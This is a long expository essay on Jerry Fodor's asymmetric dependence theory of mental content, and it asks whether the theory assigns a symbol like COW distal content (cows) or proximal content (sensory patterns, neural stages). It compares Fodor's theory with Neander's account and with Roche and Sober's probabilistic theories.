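# Fodor's Asymmetric Dependence Theory and the Choice Between Proximal and Distal Content

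## Fodor's condition and the problem it has to solve

Asymmetric dependence is the central idea in a theory of mental meaning by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017), who presented it in his book *Psychosemantics* (1987) and revised it in a long 1990 essay. Fodor tries to explain, using only causes and laws, why a thought about cows is about cows. His answer, roughly, is that many things can cause the thought, but things other than cows can cause it only because cows can.

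This draws on a view of the mind that Fodor defended for most of his career. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Jerry A. Fodor* describes thinking, on this view, as computation over mental representations, which are structured much like sentences and exist physically in the brain. So a person who believes that there is a cow in the barn has an inner sentence with a part that stands for cows. Philosophers often write the names of such parts, or symbols, in capitals, as in COW. Physically, COW might be the firing of some group of neurons. Neurons fire for many reasons, and nothing about a particular firing, considered on its own, makes it about cows, so Fodor has to explain what does.

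### The simple causal theory

One old answer is that the symbol represents a cow by resembling it, as a picture does. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gave two objections. First, resemblance is symmetric but representation isn't. A sitter resembles her portrait but doesn't represent it. Second, a thought about this tiger is about this tiger alone, even if others look exactly like it. Causation avoids both problems. It runs in one direction, and if this tiger left the tracks, its double did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the point with a photograph of one of two identical twins. It is a photograph of Judy rather than Trudy because Judy played the right part in producing it.

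The simple causal theory applies this to mental symbols. Paul Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, gives the "basic formula" that a symbol expresses the property P if it is a law that Ps cause occurrences of the symbol. On this theory, COW means cow because cows reliably cause COW.

The project is hard because Fodor, in the 1984 essay, asked for a condition on representation that contains no semantic or intentional vocabulary. This rules out "means", "refers" and "is true of", and also "believes" and "intends". An explanation that used these terms would assume what it is supposed to explain. Paul Grice, for example, explained what speakers mean by an utterance through the effect they intend it to have on an audience. That may be a good account of speech, but it doesn't explain the content of the intention. Causes and laws looked safer to use, since causation clearly belongs to the natural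 order.

### Too many causes

Suppose someone looks across a field at dusk, sees a horse, and thinks that there is a cow over there. The thought is false. But at that distance and in that light, horses cause COW in this person quite reliably, so by the basic formula COW means cow-or-horse, not cow. Since a horse is a cow-or-horse, the thought would be true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a set of alternatives joined by "or".

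In Fodor's general version of the problem, from 1984, a symbol is supposed to represent a situation S, but another situation, T, sometimes triggers it. The symbol then correlates better with "S or T" than with either one alone. So if a symbol represents whatever it correlates with best, this one represents "S or T", and it is true even when T triggers it. The same argument applies to any error, so no occurrence of a symbol could be false. That is acceptable for smoke, which (in one ordinary sense of "means") means fire only where there really is a fire, but not for beliefs, which must be capable of being wrong.

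Several philosophers tried to repair the theory by identifying a special situation in which only the right things cause the symbol. Fred Dretske proposed the learning period. While a child is acquiring COW, a teacher ensures that only cows cause it. The meaning then stays fixed, so if horses cause COW later, those uses are errors. Fodor objected that a horse at dusk would also have caused COW during the lessons, had one turned up, so the child acquired a response to cows or horses. Adding that the teacher would have corrected the child doesn't help, because the teacher's intentions would then fix the meaning, and the theory can't presuppose intentions.

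Other proposals appealed to normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance, or to the conditions in which the mind evolved to work. Boghossian repeats one of Fodor's objections to the evolutionary version, which is that thoughts cause other thoughts. A thought about horses can lead to a thought about cows even when no cow is present and the mind is working properly.

These proposals miss what Fodor calls robustness, which is that a symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes a particular occurrence of it. Horses, milk bottles, conversations and memories all cause COW, and it means cow every time. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, quotes Fodor's remark that solving the disjunction problem and explaining robustness are the same task. If that is right, it was a mistake to look for a situation in which only cows cause COW.

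A different difficulty arises even when nobody has made an error. A cow stands in full daylight, three metres away, and someone sees it. The cow does not reach into the brain and set off COW directly. Light from the cow forms a pattern on the retina, the pattern starts a train of processing, and the processing ends in COW. With an arrow for "causes", the chain is:

cow → sensory pattern → COW

If it is a law that cows cause COW, it is presumably also a law that patterns of this kind cause COW. Fodor therefore has to explain why the symbol means the cow, the distal cause out in the environment, and not the pattern, a proximal cause (or sensory projection) nearer to the symbol. This is called the stopping problem, or distality problem, because a solution has to specify the link in the causal chain at which the meaning stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same problem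 arises for hearing, where the candidates include the sound, the vibration of the eardrum and the movement of a small bone in the ear.

Better viewing conditions do not solve this problem. A horse seen at dusk causes COW through a separate chain that joins the cow's chain partway along, and daylight or a closer look will usually remove it. But the retinal pattern is present whenever anyone sees a cow, however good the conditions. The problem also affects the account of error, because the horse at dusk really did produce a cow-like pattern. If COW meant the pattern, the observer in the field would again have made no mistake.

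### Fodor's condition

Fodor's proposal drops the search for a special situation. It lets all the causes of COW stand and asks how they depend on one another. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, applied to cows, COW means cow if:

1. it is a law that cows cause COW;
2. for anything else that actually causes COW, its doing so depends asymmetrically on cows' causing COW;
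3. this dependence is synchronic: it holds at a time, and does not consist in how a connection came about.

Cohen, in *Information and Content*, calls the 1990 version Fodor's most complete statement of the view. That version also requires that cows have actually caused some occurrences of COW. To secure robustness, it further requires that some occurrences of COW actually have causes other than cows, as Mariano notes in *Double Disjunctivitis*.

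Law B depends asymmetrically on law A when breaking A would break B, but breaking B would leave A in place. Breaking a law here just means supposing that causes of that kind no longer produce that effect. Rønning compares this to bike riding, which requires bikes, although bikes can exist without anyone riding them. When every other cause of a symbol depends in this way on one cause, that cause is the symbol's dependence base, and on Fodor's theory it is what the symbol means.

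In the example of the horse at dusk, the laws cow → COW and horse → COW both hold. If cows no longer caused COW, horses wouldn't either, because the horse caused COW by looking like a cow, and looking like a cow would no longer have that effect. But if horses no longer caused COW, because the observer had bought better glasses or learned to look at the neck, cows would still cause it. The horse law depends on the cow law but not vice versa, so COW means cow, and the thought at dusk was a mistake.

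The same test rules out the alternative reading, on which COW means cow-or-horse. Cows-or-horses cause COW only because cows do, and that disjunctive law can fail because horses stop causing COW, while cow → COW survives. A question such as "Which animal gives milk?" also causes COW, but Fodor would say it does so only because cows do. A symbol can still have a truly disjunctive meaning. Cummins (1989) explains in *Covariance II* that in such cases neither kind of cause depends on the other for its connection to the symbol, so the symbol expresses the disjunction.

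To explain why the horse causes COW only because cows do, it seems natural to say that the observer mistook it for a cow, but Fodor has forbidden himself expressions like "mistook it for". He responds by separating the condition from the mechanisms that satisfy it. In a 1987 passage that Cummins quotes, Fodor considers protons, which people detect only with instruments and a good deal of inference. He argues that for PROTON to mean proton, the connection with protons only has to obtain, "however it is mediated". Inference may mediate the connection, as long as the condition itself doesn't mention inference.

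This keeps semantic terms out of the wording of the condition. It does less to settle whether the dependencies would exist if COW did not already mean cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia names several critics who think they would not.

In 1984 Fodor had asked for an "if and only if" condition, but by 1990 he was content with a sufficient one. As Cohen puts it, his task was to show how a mental symbol could have content, and he did not have to show that human symbols get theirs in this way. A symbol that has a meaning but lacks the dependencies is therefore no objection to the theory, but one that satisfies the condition for one thing and means another would refute it. COW would be an ordinary example of such a symbol if it turned out to satisfy the condition for a sensory pattern while meaning cow.

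### Why the dependence must hold at a time

The condition includes the word "synchronic" to rule out cases like that of a conditioned dog. Food makes the dog salivate, and if a bell rings before every meal, the bell eventually makes it salivate too. The bell has this effect only because food had it first, while food's effect never depended on the bell. This looks like asymmetric dependence, and if it were the right kind, the dog's salivation would mean food. But it doesn't, at least in the sense in which COW means cow, because the salivation isn't false when the bell rings and no food follows.

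Fodor discussed this kind of case in 1987, and the synchronic clause excludes it. The bell's dependence on food is diachronic, since it lies in the history of the training. Once the training is over, the bell's connection to salivation exists in its own right. If food stopped producing saliva this afternoon, the bell would still produce it this afternoon, even if the response faded over the following weeks. So at any given moment after the training, bell → salivation does not depend on food → salivation, and the condition is not met.

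The same clause keeps the theory from assigning the wrong content to symbols that people learn indirectly. Cohen imagines someone who learned AARDVARK entirely from pictures. Aardvarks cause the symbol in this person only because pictures did so first, so a theory that based meaning on this history could wrongly imply that AARDVARK means aardvark pictures. Fodor held that the present dependence runs the other way, so that once the person has the symbol, pictures would not cause it unless aardvarks did. Many town children learn COW from picture books, so the theory needs this result for ordinary cases too.

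### Laws, counterfactuals and nearest worlds

"Cows cause COW" cannot be a strict law, because people often walk past cows without thinking about them. Hilary Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, explains what Fodor has in mind by comparing it to a law in geology. A geologist may call it a law that, other things being equal, rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another. Such a law allows exceptions but still supports explanations. Putnam thinks the corresponding claim about the English word "cat" is even weaker, and amounts to saying that cats frequently cause people to use the word. Cohen reads the laws as holding other things being equal, so they do not cover cows in dark rooms or cows in front of inattentive people.

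For Fodor, the dependence holds among laws, and a law is a relation between properties. He took these relations to be more basic than counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if things were different. He also thought that someone could know that two properties are lawfully related without knowing much about which counterfactuals follow.

Few readers have managed to discuss the condition without counterfactuals. Boghossian has some sympathy with Fodor's distrust of them, but says that without any account of laws, readers need some way to understand the theory, and that Fodor himself sometimes slips into counterfactual talk. In Boghossian's first restatement, if cows lost the power to cause COW, every other cause would lose it too, but any other cause could lose it without cows losing it.

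Philosophers commonly analyze counterfactuals in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been, some nearer to the actual world (more like it) and some further off. Translated naively into these terms, the restatement implies that there is no possible world in which horses cause COW and cows don't. That is too strong. Mariano recounts Ned Block's objection to Fodor that there is surely a possible world in which the word "cow", taken as a mere string of letters or sounds, means tree. In that world, trees cause the string and cows do not.

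Fodor replied that Block's world requires two separate changes, since cows have to stop causing the string and trees have to start causing it. He had claimed only that if the cow connection breaks and all else stays equal, the other connections break too.

So nearness has to carry the weight. In the formulation that Boghossian settles on, which he takes from Fodor, the theory requires a world W such that:

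- in W, cows cause COW and nothing else does; and
- W is nearer to the actual world than any world where something other than a cow causes COW and cows themselves fail to.

In the dusk case, W is like the actual world except that nobody ever mistakes a horse for a cow, and no thought or question brings cows to mind. In a competing world, horses might trigger COW while cows do not. Fodor would place such a world further away because it requires a further explanation of how horses can trigger COW when cows no longer can.

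Boghossian objects that Fodor's formulation relies on W, a situation in which only cows cause COW, although Fodor had criticised his rivals for relying on situations of that sort. Fodor answered that his rivals needed their situation to be compatible with the laws of nature, while W is not. In the actual world, it is a law that horses at dusk cause COW, and W violates that law. Boghossian accepts this difference but denies that it helps Fodor.

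Putnam's more basic complaint is that nobody in ordinary life says "if cats didn't cause 'cat'", and he would ask anyone who did what situation they had in mind. They might tell him to imagine the word referring to something else, but Fodor can't give that answer because he is trying to define reference. Fodor has to assume that such counterfactuals have truth values that don't depend on facts about meaning. That assumption seems reasonable for the horse. It is harder to be confident about it for two links of a single causal chain, where someone has to decide which link fails when the law no longer holds.

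Fodor did apply his test to one such chain. Fires cause smoke and smoke causes SMOKE, so fires reliably cause SMOKE, yet the symbol means smoke. His explanation, in a passage of 1990 that Rønning quotes, is that if fires stopped producing smoke, smoke would still cause SMOKE, whereas if smoke stopped causing SMOKE, fires would stop causing it too. The fire's connection with the symbol depends on the smoke's connection, and there is no dependence the other way. That is the right result. But the winner is the cause nearer to the symbol, and the cow's chain has the same shape:

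fire → smoke → SMOKE

cow → sensory pattern → COW

Boghossian raises the worry immediately after stating the theory. A cow causes COW only by producing some sensory pattern, and such patterns would plausibly cause COW even if no cow had produced them. The synchronic clause doesn't remove the worry, since both connections hold at the same time. Fodor thought he could answer it because almost any pattern might make somebody think of a cow, and nobody could list all the patterns that might. But we can still ask whether the condition selects the cow or the sensory pattern in a chain with one cow, one pattern and one symbol.

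## A cow recognised through a single sensory route

Suppose someone can recognise cows only by a single pattern on the retina. Cows always produce this pattern, and no other pattern leads to COW. Mooing and the smell of a barn have no effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the same case for dogs and describes it as unrealistic. The case is still useful because the chain has only two links, so it is easy to go through every way of breaking it.

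### Breaking each link

Three laws hold here: cows cause the pattern, the pattern causes COW, and cows cause COW. The third holds only because the first two do.

The law cow → pattern could fail because cows came to look different, perhaps through breeding, or because permanent fog hid them. The person's brain would be unchanged, so the old pattern would still cause COW if it reached the retina from another source, such as a painting. The law pattern → COW could fail because the person had a brain injury or unlearned the response. Cows would still produce the pattern, but the pattern would no longer cause COW. The law cow → COW fails only if at least one of these two laws fails, and either failure is enough.

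| What changes | cow → pattern | pattern → COW | cow → COW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | holds | holds | holds |
| Cows come to look different | fails | holds | fails |
| The brain stops responding to the pattern | holds | fails | fails |
| Both | fails | fails | fails |

If cows came to look different, the pattern would still cause COW, but cows would not. If the pattern stopped causing COW, cows would stop too, because they cause COW only through the pattern. The cow's connection with COW therefore depends asymmetrically on the pattern's, so by Fodor's condition the content of COW is the pattern.

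A defender of Fodor could object that this result relies on breaking cow → COW by changing how cows look. If the brain stops responding to the pattern instead, the cow's law and the pattern's law fail together. But allowing only that kind of failure would make the dependence mutual, so neither cause would be the dependence base. Fodor would also struggle to rule out a change in how cows look, because his own treatment of SMOKE supposes that fires stop producing smoke, which breaks the chain at the corresponding link.

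This also affects the argument that horses at dusk cause COW only because cows do. That argument assumed that looking like a cow no longer affected the observer, which means that pattern → COW had failed. If cows had merely come to look different, a horse at dusk would still produce the old pattern, and so would still cause COW. Horses can therefore still cause COW after some changes that stop cows from causing it, but not if the pattern itself stops causing it.

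### Checking the conditions

The pattern meets all three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the theory. It is a law that the pattern causes COW. Everything else that causes COW in this simple case, whether a cow or a horse at dusk, does so by producing the pattern, so its connection to COW depends asymmetrically on the pattern's connection to COW. The dependence is also synchronic, because if the brain stopped responding to the pattern, cows would immediately stop causing COW, whatever the person had learned first.

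The cow meets the first condition but not the second. Patterns are not cows but also cause COW, so the second condition requires the connection between patterns and COW to depend on the connection between cows and COW, and the table shows that it does not.

Fodor's possible-worlds formulation doesn't make cows the content of COW either. It requires a world in which cows cause COW and nothing else does. As long as cows cause COW through the pattern, there is no such world, because the pattern causes COW wherever cows do. A world in which the pattern has lost its effect and cows trigger COW by some new means would require two separate changes, and Fodor dismissed Block's world of tree-caused "cow"s because it also required two.

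Fodor has a better defence in his longer list of conditions from 1990. The list includes a robustness condition, which requires that some occurrences of a symbol have causes other than the thing it means. On a literal reading, the pattern meets this condition, since cows cause COW and are not patterns. Fodor read the condition more strictly. He considered a chain in which As cause Bs and Bs cause Cs, and he denied that Cs thereby mean B, because every C that an A causes is also caused by a B. Robustness would require some Cs that no B had caused. In this case, the pattern causes every occurrence of COW, so it fails the stricter condition.

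This keeps COW from meaning the pattern, but the cow still fails the second condition. Nothing satisfies all the conditions, so the theory assigns COW no meaning. This doesn't refute Fodor, who claimed only that the conditions are jointly sufficient for meaning, but it is an awkward result for a theory that was supposed to show how COW could mean cow.

The defence also fails if a thought about milk sometimes causes COW with no pattern on the retina. Some occurrences of COW then have a cause other than the pattern, as robustness requires. On Fodor's view, the thought causes COW only because cows do, and cows cause COW only because the pattern does. So if the pattern stopped causing COW, the thought would too, but if the thought stopped, the pattern would still cause COW. The pattern is therefore the dependence base again, and it is now robust. A person with one sensory route to cows and an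 ordinary capacity for association would satisfy even the longer list of conditions, and the theory would wrongly make the pattern the content of COW.

Whether the content is wrong depends on how one thinks about such a limited creature. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, reports that Fred Dretske accepted something close to this result in 1986. Dretske thought that if an organism has only one mechanism for detecting something, there is no principled way to say that its inner state represents the distant thing, and the organism has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation". One of his examples was a bacterium that detects north with an internal magnet. Fodor could say much the same about a person who can recognise cows from only one view. He actually answers that real recognition has many routes, but Adams and Aizawa (1997) dispute his reasoning in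 *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

### Why the content does not stop at the retina

So far the intermediary has been a retinal pattern, but the retina is an arbitrary place to stop. A fuller version of the chain is:

cow → retinal pattern → optic nerve → visual cortex → COW

Suppose that the retina stopped driving the optic nerve. Neither cows nor retinal patterns would then cause COW, but the right activity in the nerve still would. The retinal pattern's link to COW therefore depends asymmetrically on the nerve activity's link, just as the cow's link depended on the retinal pattern's, so the content of COW moves inward to the nerve activity. The same argument, applied to the nerve's connection to the cortex, moves the content further inward.

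The argument works for a chain of any length. If a link breaks, the causes before the break lose their connection with COW, while those after it keep theirs. Each cause's connection with COW therefore depends asymmetrically on the connections of all the later causes. Only the last cause's connection does not depend on another, so the three-condition version of the theory makes COW mean that cause. In a brain this would be some neural event just before COW, and in an artificial neural network it would be activity in the preceding layer.

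In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober quote a similar worry from Artiga and Sebastián about statistical theories of content. Researchers usually take the fusiform face area, a brain region, to represent faces. Its activity is statistically related to faces, but it is normally related at least as closely to earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals. A theory that assigns content by the strength of the statistical relation would then imply that the face area represents the thalamus.

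It is worse for COW to mean a group of cortical neurons than to mean a retinal pattern. The shape of a retinal pattern depends partly on the cow, and one can imagine a creature that cares about patterns of light. It is hard to see why anyone's thoughts should be about a particular group of neurons in their own cortex. Roche and Sober distinguish the distality problem, which is to allow beliefs about things outside the body, from the "solipsism problem", which is to allow beliefs about things outside the mind. If the last cause of COW is itself part of the mind's processing, then COW is about something inside both the body and the mind, and neither problem is solved.

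Error also becomes nearly impossible. If a thought means that a certain neural event is occurring, and that event normally triggers the thought, the thought could be false only if something triggered it without the event.

There may not even be a last cause. If the process leading to COW is continuous, there is always a later stage between any given stage and the symbol, just as there is always another number between 0.99 and 1. Any stage's connection with COW then depends asymmetrically on a later stage's connection with it, so no stage is the dependence base and COW has no meaning under the theory.

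Fodor could reply that his condition concerns laws relating kinds of things, and that the sciences don't recognise a separate kind for every instant of a neural process. Perhaps neuroscience would divide the chain into a few dozen stages. That would restore a last cause, but it would be a neural one. If every occurrence of COW had to pass through that final stage, no occurrence would have any other cause, so the strict reading of robustness would exclude that stage and the theory would again select no content.

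### Is the difficulty peculiar to Fodor?

Garson shows that the same problem arises for theories that explain content by biological function. Worms reliably activate a cluster of cells in the toad's midbrain, called T5(2) cells. On Karen Neander's theory, roughly, this activity represents a worm because a mechanism in the toad has the function of producing it in response to worms. But the mechanism also has the function of producing it in response to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, because it responds to worms by responding to those patterns.

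Neander's solution uses an asymmetry that runs in the opposite direction from Fodor's. She holds that a later link in the causal chain carries information about an earlier one, but not vice versa. Her rule chooses the candidate that the other carries information about. The retinal pattern carries information about the worm, so the rule chooses the worm. A causal theory therefore need not favour the nearer cause. However, her rule can select a cause that is too distant. Garson recounts Peter Schulte's example of an insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium, which toads need. Its redness carries information about the potassium, so the toad's perceptual state would represent a hidden nutrient, although Neander wanted such states to represent only visible surface properties.

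Roche and Sober make the comparison much more systematically for what they call purely probabilistic causal theories. Such a theory determines the content of a perceptual belief using only the belief's possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with it. The table gives their results for the basic theories. They list eight, but two are equivalent, because if a cause raises the probability of a belief, the belief also raises the probability of the cause.

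| The content is the candidate cause that... | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| is certain, given the belief | fails | fails |
| makes the belief certain | can handle | fails |
| raises the probability of the belief | can handle | fails |
| is more probable than any rival, given the belief | fails | can handle |
| makes the belief more probable than any rival does | can handle | fails |
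| gains more probability from the belief than any rival | can handle | fails |
| adds more probability to the belief than any rival | can handle | fails |

None of these theories handles both problems. Roche and Sober then combined the theories' criteria into 240 hybrids, each requiring either that all of its criteria hold or that at least one does. None of the hybrids handles both problems either.

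The test is lenient. A theory "can handle" a problem if it gives the right answer on at least one assignment of probabilities, however odd. A theory fails only if no assignment works, so the failures are much more informative than the successes.

Most of the failures on distality come from a property called screening off. Once it is settled whether the pattern is present, learning that a cow is present makes no further difference to the probability of COW. Writing Pr(A | B) for the probability of A given B, it follows that:

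Pr(COW | cow) = Pr(pattern | cow) × Pr(COW | pattern) + Pr(no pattern | cow) × Pr(COW | no pattern)

Suppose a cow produces the pattern 80% of the time, the pattern produces COW 90% of the time, and COW occurs 1% of the time without the pattern. Then the probability of COW given a cow is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 72%, compared with 90% given the pattern. The probability given a cow is a weighted average of the probabilities with and without the pattern, so it is lower than the probability given the pattern whenever cows sometimes fail to produce it.

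Only one basic theory avoids this problem, the one that takes a belief to be about whichever cause is most probable given the belief. Roche and Sober prove that it can handle distality with an example in which, given the belief, the distal cause has a probability of about 0.68 and the proximal cause about 0.63. The distal cause is more probable because it is always present when the proximal cause is, and is sometimes present by coincidence when the belief occurs without the proximal cause. But Fodor's 1984 argument still defeats the theory, because "cow or horse" is more probable than "cow" if horses sometimes accompany the belief.

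Roche and Sober found a theory that passes both tests. It squares the probability of each candidate before and after taking the belief into account, and chooses the candidate whose squared probability increases most. They call the measure "rather strange-looking" and do not endorse it. The theory also fails a stricter version of the disjunction problem, in which both the right cause and the wrong one make the belief more likely, as cows and distant horses presumably do.

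Asymmetric dependence gives the same results as most of the theories in the table, at least when there is a single route and COW has some causes besides the pattern. It can separate cows from horses if pattern → COW is the link that fails, but it puts the content too close to the symbol. Both results arise because the cow affects COW only through the pattern. To that extent, a wider family of theories shares the difficulty.

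The proof doesn't cover Fodor's theory, though, because dependence between laws is not a matter of probabilities alone. Suppose that every cow produced the pattern and nothing else ever did. Cows and patterns would then have exactly the same probabilities in relation to COW, and no purely probabilistic theory could distinguish them. Fodor's condition still could, because cows might have looked different, and under it the content of COW would be the pattern.

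## A cow recognised through many routes

People recognise cows in many ways. A farmer may see an outline on a hill, hear a moo behind a hedge, smell a barn, or learn from a neighbour that there is a cow in the lane. Fodor used this variety in the second part of his 1990 essay *A Theory of Content* to argue that COW does not mean a sensory pattern.

If cows can cause COW by many routes, no particular pattern is necessary. If a certain look stopped causing COW, cows would still cause it through their sound or smell. An opponent could answer that cows cause COW only because they produce this look or that sound or that smell, so COW means the whole set of alternatives. In a passage that Boghossian quotes, Fodor asks how the opponent would finish the list. People use background beliefs to identify cows, and in someone with suitable beliefs "the barest whiff or glimpse of cow can do the job". A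 broken fence might cause COW in a farmer who knows that only the cows break fences. Fodor concludes that almost any pattern could lead from a cow to a thought about cows, in some person on some occasion.

The list is therefore an open disjunction, a set of alternatives that nobody can complete. Boghossian takes Fodor's point to be that a primitive symbol, one without simpler symbols as parts, cannot refer to an open disjunction. COW is primitive, unlike the phrase "this look or that sound", which has a part for each alternative.

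Fodor's reply depends on there being many routes and on nobody being able to list them all. To see how much the number of routes contributes by itself, we can consider a case where the list of routes is short and complete.

### Three routes

Suppose someone recognises cows only by their look, sound and smell. Each route has two links, one from the cow to a sensory pattern and one from that pattern to COW. Cows cause COW as long as both links of at least one route work.

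| What changes | look → COW | sound → COW | smell → COW | cow → COW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| The brain stops responding to the look | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| The brain stops responding to all three patterns | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Cows stop producing all three patterns | holds | holds | holds | fails |

If the brain stops responding to the look of a cow, the sound and the smell still cause COW, and so do cows. The look is therefore not the dependence base, and the same reasoning rules out the sound and the smell.

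The cow is not the dependence base either, because the patterns' connections with COW do not depend on the cow's. Cows would no longer cause COW if they stopped producing all three patterns, but each pattern still would if it reached the person from another source, such as a film or a bottle of scent.

Counting the combinations gives the same result. Each of the six links can work or fail, so there are 64 combinations. In 14 of them cows cause COW but the look does not, and in nine the look causes COW but cows do not, so neither connection depends on the other.

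The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches this conclusion for dogs, using a large set of patterns instead of three, and says that the more realistic assumption does not "so much solve the problem as transform it". When there was only one route, the theory gave COW the wrong meaning, or none if robustness excluded the pattern. With several routes it gives COW no meaning, because no law is left on which all the others depend. Nearly all human concepts of things in the environment work through several senses, so the theory would apply to very few of them.

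Fodor gets the result he wants if the links from cows to patterns are held fixed and only the brain's responses can change. Cows then stop causing COW only when all three patterns have stopped causing it. If just one pattern stops, cows still cause COW through the other two. Each pattern's connection to COW therefore depends asymmetrically on the cow's. With a single route, the same restriction only made the dependence mutual, so the extra routes do help. The one remaining rival is the set of three patterns taken together, and Fodor's remark about open disjunctions was directed at rivals of that kind.

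Fodor has some grounds for insisting on the restriction, because his laws hold only when other things are equal. Shutting every cow in a sealed barn arguably wouldn't break the law that cows cause COW, since the law never covered cows that nobody can see, hear or smell. But if breeders gave cows a new look, sound and smell, those cows would stand in plain view without causing COW, and the old patterns would still cause it.

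The restriction would also undermine Fodor's account of SMOKE, which relied on supposing that fires stop producing smoke. If he had to keep the link between fires and smoke fixed, fires would stop causing SMOKE only if smoke also stopped causing it, and he could no longer explain why the symbol means smoke.

### The three patterns as one cause

An opponent can treat "look or sound or smell" as a single cause of COW. To decide whether it is the dependence base, we need to know what it takes to break a law about a disjunction.

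Suppose first that the law holds as long as one alternative works. It fails only if the brain stops responding to all three patterns, and in that case cows stop causing COW too. But it survives if cows stop producing the patterns, or if the brain stops responding to any one of them. Every other connection depends asymmetrically on this law, so COW means look-or-sound-or-smell. At least one pattern causes COW in 56 of the 64 combinations. Cows also cause COW in 37 of those 56 but not in the other 19, and they never cause it when none of the patterns does.

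The kind of probabilities that Roche and Sober study behave similarly. With three routes, the look no longer screens off the cow from COW, because someone may still hear a cow that nobody can see. But given which of the three patterns are present, the presence of a cow makes no further difference to the probability of COW.

If the law requires every alternative to work, it fails for a person who loses the sense of smell, even though cows still cause COW in that person by sight and sound. So the connection between cows and COW does not depend on this law, which means that neither the disjunction nor anything else is the dependence base.

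Fodor has a good reason to say that a disjunctive law holds only if every alternative causes COW. The argument that COW does not mean cow-or-horse assumed that the cow-or-horse law fails as soon as horses stop causing COW. If cows alone could sustain that law, it would fail only when cows stopped causing COW too. Since horses are supposed to stop whenever cows do, the cow law and the cow-or-horse law would always fail together, so neither would depend asymmetrically on the other.

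So if Fodor treats both disjunctions alike, he can exclude look-or-sound-or-smell even though the list is short and complete. But he still has no dependence base, because the patterns keep causing COW after cows stop producing them.

Fodor needs a reason to reject this particular disjunction, which is why the openness of the list matters. Denying that disjunctions figure in laws at all would be too strong, because he allows that some symbols have disjunctive meanings.

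### How open is the list?

Fodor's passage concerns what might lead from a cow to a cow-thought "for some cow-thinker on some or other cow-spotting occasion". The list of such routes is probably endless across all people and occasions. But the dependence has to hold at a time, and given the beliefs a particular farmer has at noon today, some patterns would cause COW in the farmer and others would not. The list for that farmer at that time may be far too long to write out, but it is not obviously open in the sense that nothing determines what belongs on it.

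Fodor could reply that a law about COW has to cover everyone who has the symbol, whatever else they believe. If COW meant the patterns that would cause it in this farmer at noon, learning that only the cows break fences would change its meaning, and the farmer and the neighbour would rarely mean the same thing by it. This is an excellent reason to want COW to mean cow, but it comes from what people expect of meaning, not from the dependencies that were supposed to explain meaning.

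The reply also works only for a thinker with many beliefs. Rønning describes Fodor as an "intentional atomist", someone who thinks a system could have just one state with content. A creature whose only such state was COW would have no theory about fences or anything else. It would respond to whatever patterns its senses and wiring allowed, and that list could be short. The same difficulty arises for an artificial network with a finite list of possible inputs. Fodor thought that even in people, perceptual systems use very little general knowledge, mainly facts about how distant objects affect the senses. The list becomes open-ended only once reasoning takes over from perception.

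An opponent might try to shorten the list by describing what its members have in common. "Any pattern that causes COW" covers them all, but it is trivial that patterns that cause COW cause COW, so this gives no law. "Any pattern that comes from a cow" is a better candidate, because it is short, contains no disjunction and picks out something inside the person. But the brain does not respond to where a pattern came from, and exactly the same pattern produced by a film would also cause COW. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's statement of the theory, the condition covers only things of kind Y that cause the symbol as Ys, that is, because they are Ys. Coming from a cow is not what makes the pattern cause COW, so Fodor can reject this candidate.

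Suppose the list of patterns that cause COW is open-ended and no symbol can mean what is on it. This rules out one rival candidate for the meaning of COW, but it does not make cows the dependence base, which requires every other cause of COW to lose its effect when cows lose theirs. An endless supply of patterns makes this requirement harder to meet, because each pattern might still cause COW after cows had stopped doing so. A neighbour's remark is especially difficult to accommodate, since "There's a cow in the lane" could still bring cows to mind even if breeding had completely changed how cows look, sound and smell.

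### Fodor's two reasons

According to the abstract of their paper, Adams and Aizawa challenge the two reasons Fodor gives for why his theory does not make symbols mean sensory stimulations. The argument about dogs and their many sensory patterns comes from Adams and Aizawa's Stanford Encyclopedia article.

Besides his point about open disjunctions, Fodor also gives the robustness reply that a pattern cannot be the meaning of COW if it causes every occurrence of COW. This reply had some force against a single pattern, but it has less against several, because the sound and the smell cause occurrences of COW that the look does not. The look therefore passes the robustness test even on Fodor's strict reading, and only the lack of a suitable dependence keeps it from being the meaning. The three patterns together still fail the test if they cause every occurrence of COW, but they pass, as the single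 pattern did, once a thought about milk can also cause COW.

Rønning finds a tension between this reply and Fodor's treatment of SMOKE. Fodor says that SMOKE means smoke, the intermediate cause in its chain, although he denies in general that the last effect in a chain means the intermediate cause. Rønning reconciles the two by supposing that things other than smoke sometimes cause SMOKE. This is plausible, but so is the supposition that things other than sensory patterns sometimes cause COW, in which case the patterns would satisfy the robustness requirement too.

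A defender might argue instead that the sensory routes are only the mechanism behind the law that cows cause COW. Fodor did discuss laws that depend on underlying mechanisms. In Rønning's account, the example is a large-scale law, A → D, that holds only because of a smaller-scale law, B → C. The dependence is asymmetric, but Fodor denies that it gives C a meaning, because one law is about what causes D and the other is about what causes C. Only a dependence between two laws about the same symbol counts. This excludes some parts of the mechanism, such as a law by which one nerve cell excites another, but not look → COW, which is a law about COW.

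### Would people drop a pattern that no longer came from cows?

A more promising defence starts from how people learn. If cows came to look different, people who saw the old look would at first think a cow was there, and then find something else. After a few such mistakes, they would stop associating the look with cows. So the look seems to cause COW only as long as cows have it, which is a dependence in the direction Fodor needs.

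But unlearning takes time, and the synchronic clause requires a dependent law to break at the same moment as the law it depends on. Suppose the look of all cows changed overnight. A farmer who had not yet seen them would have the same brain as the evening before, so the old look would still cause COW.

Fodor can't easily relax the clause. If gradual unlearning counted as dependence, the case of the conditioned dog would be a problem again, because the bell also eventually loses its effect if food never follows it.

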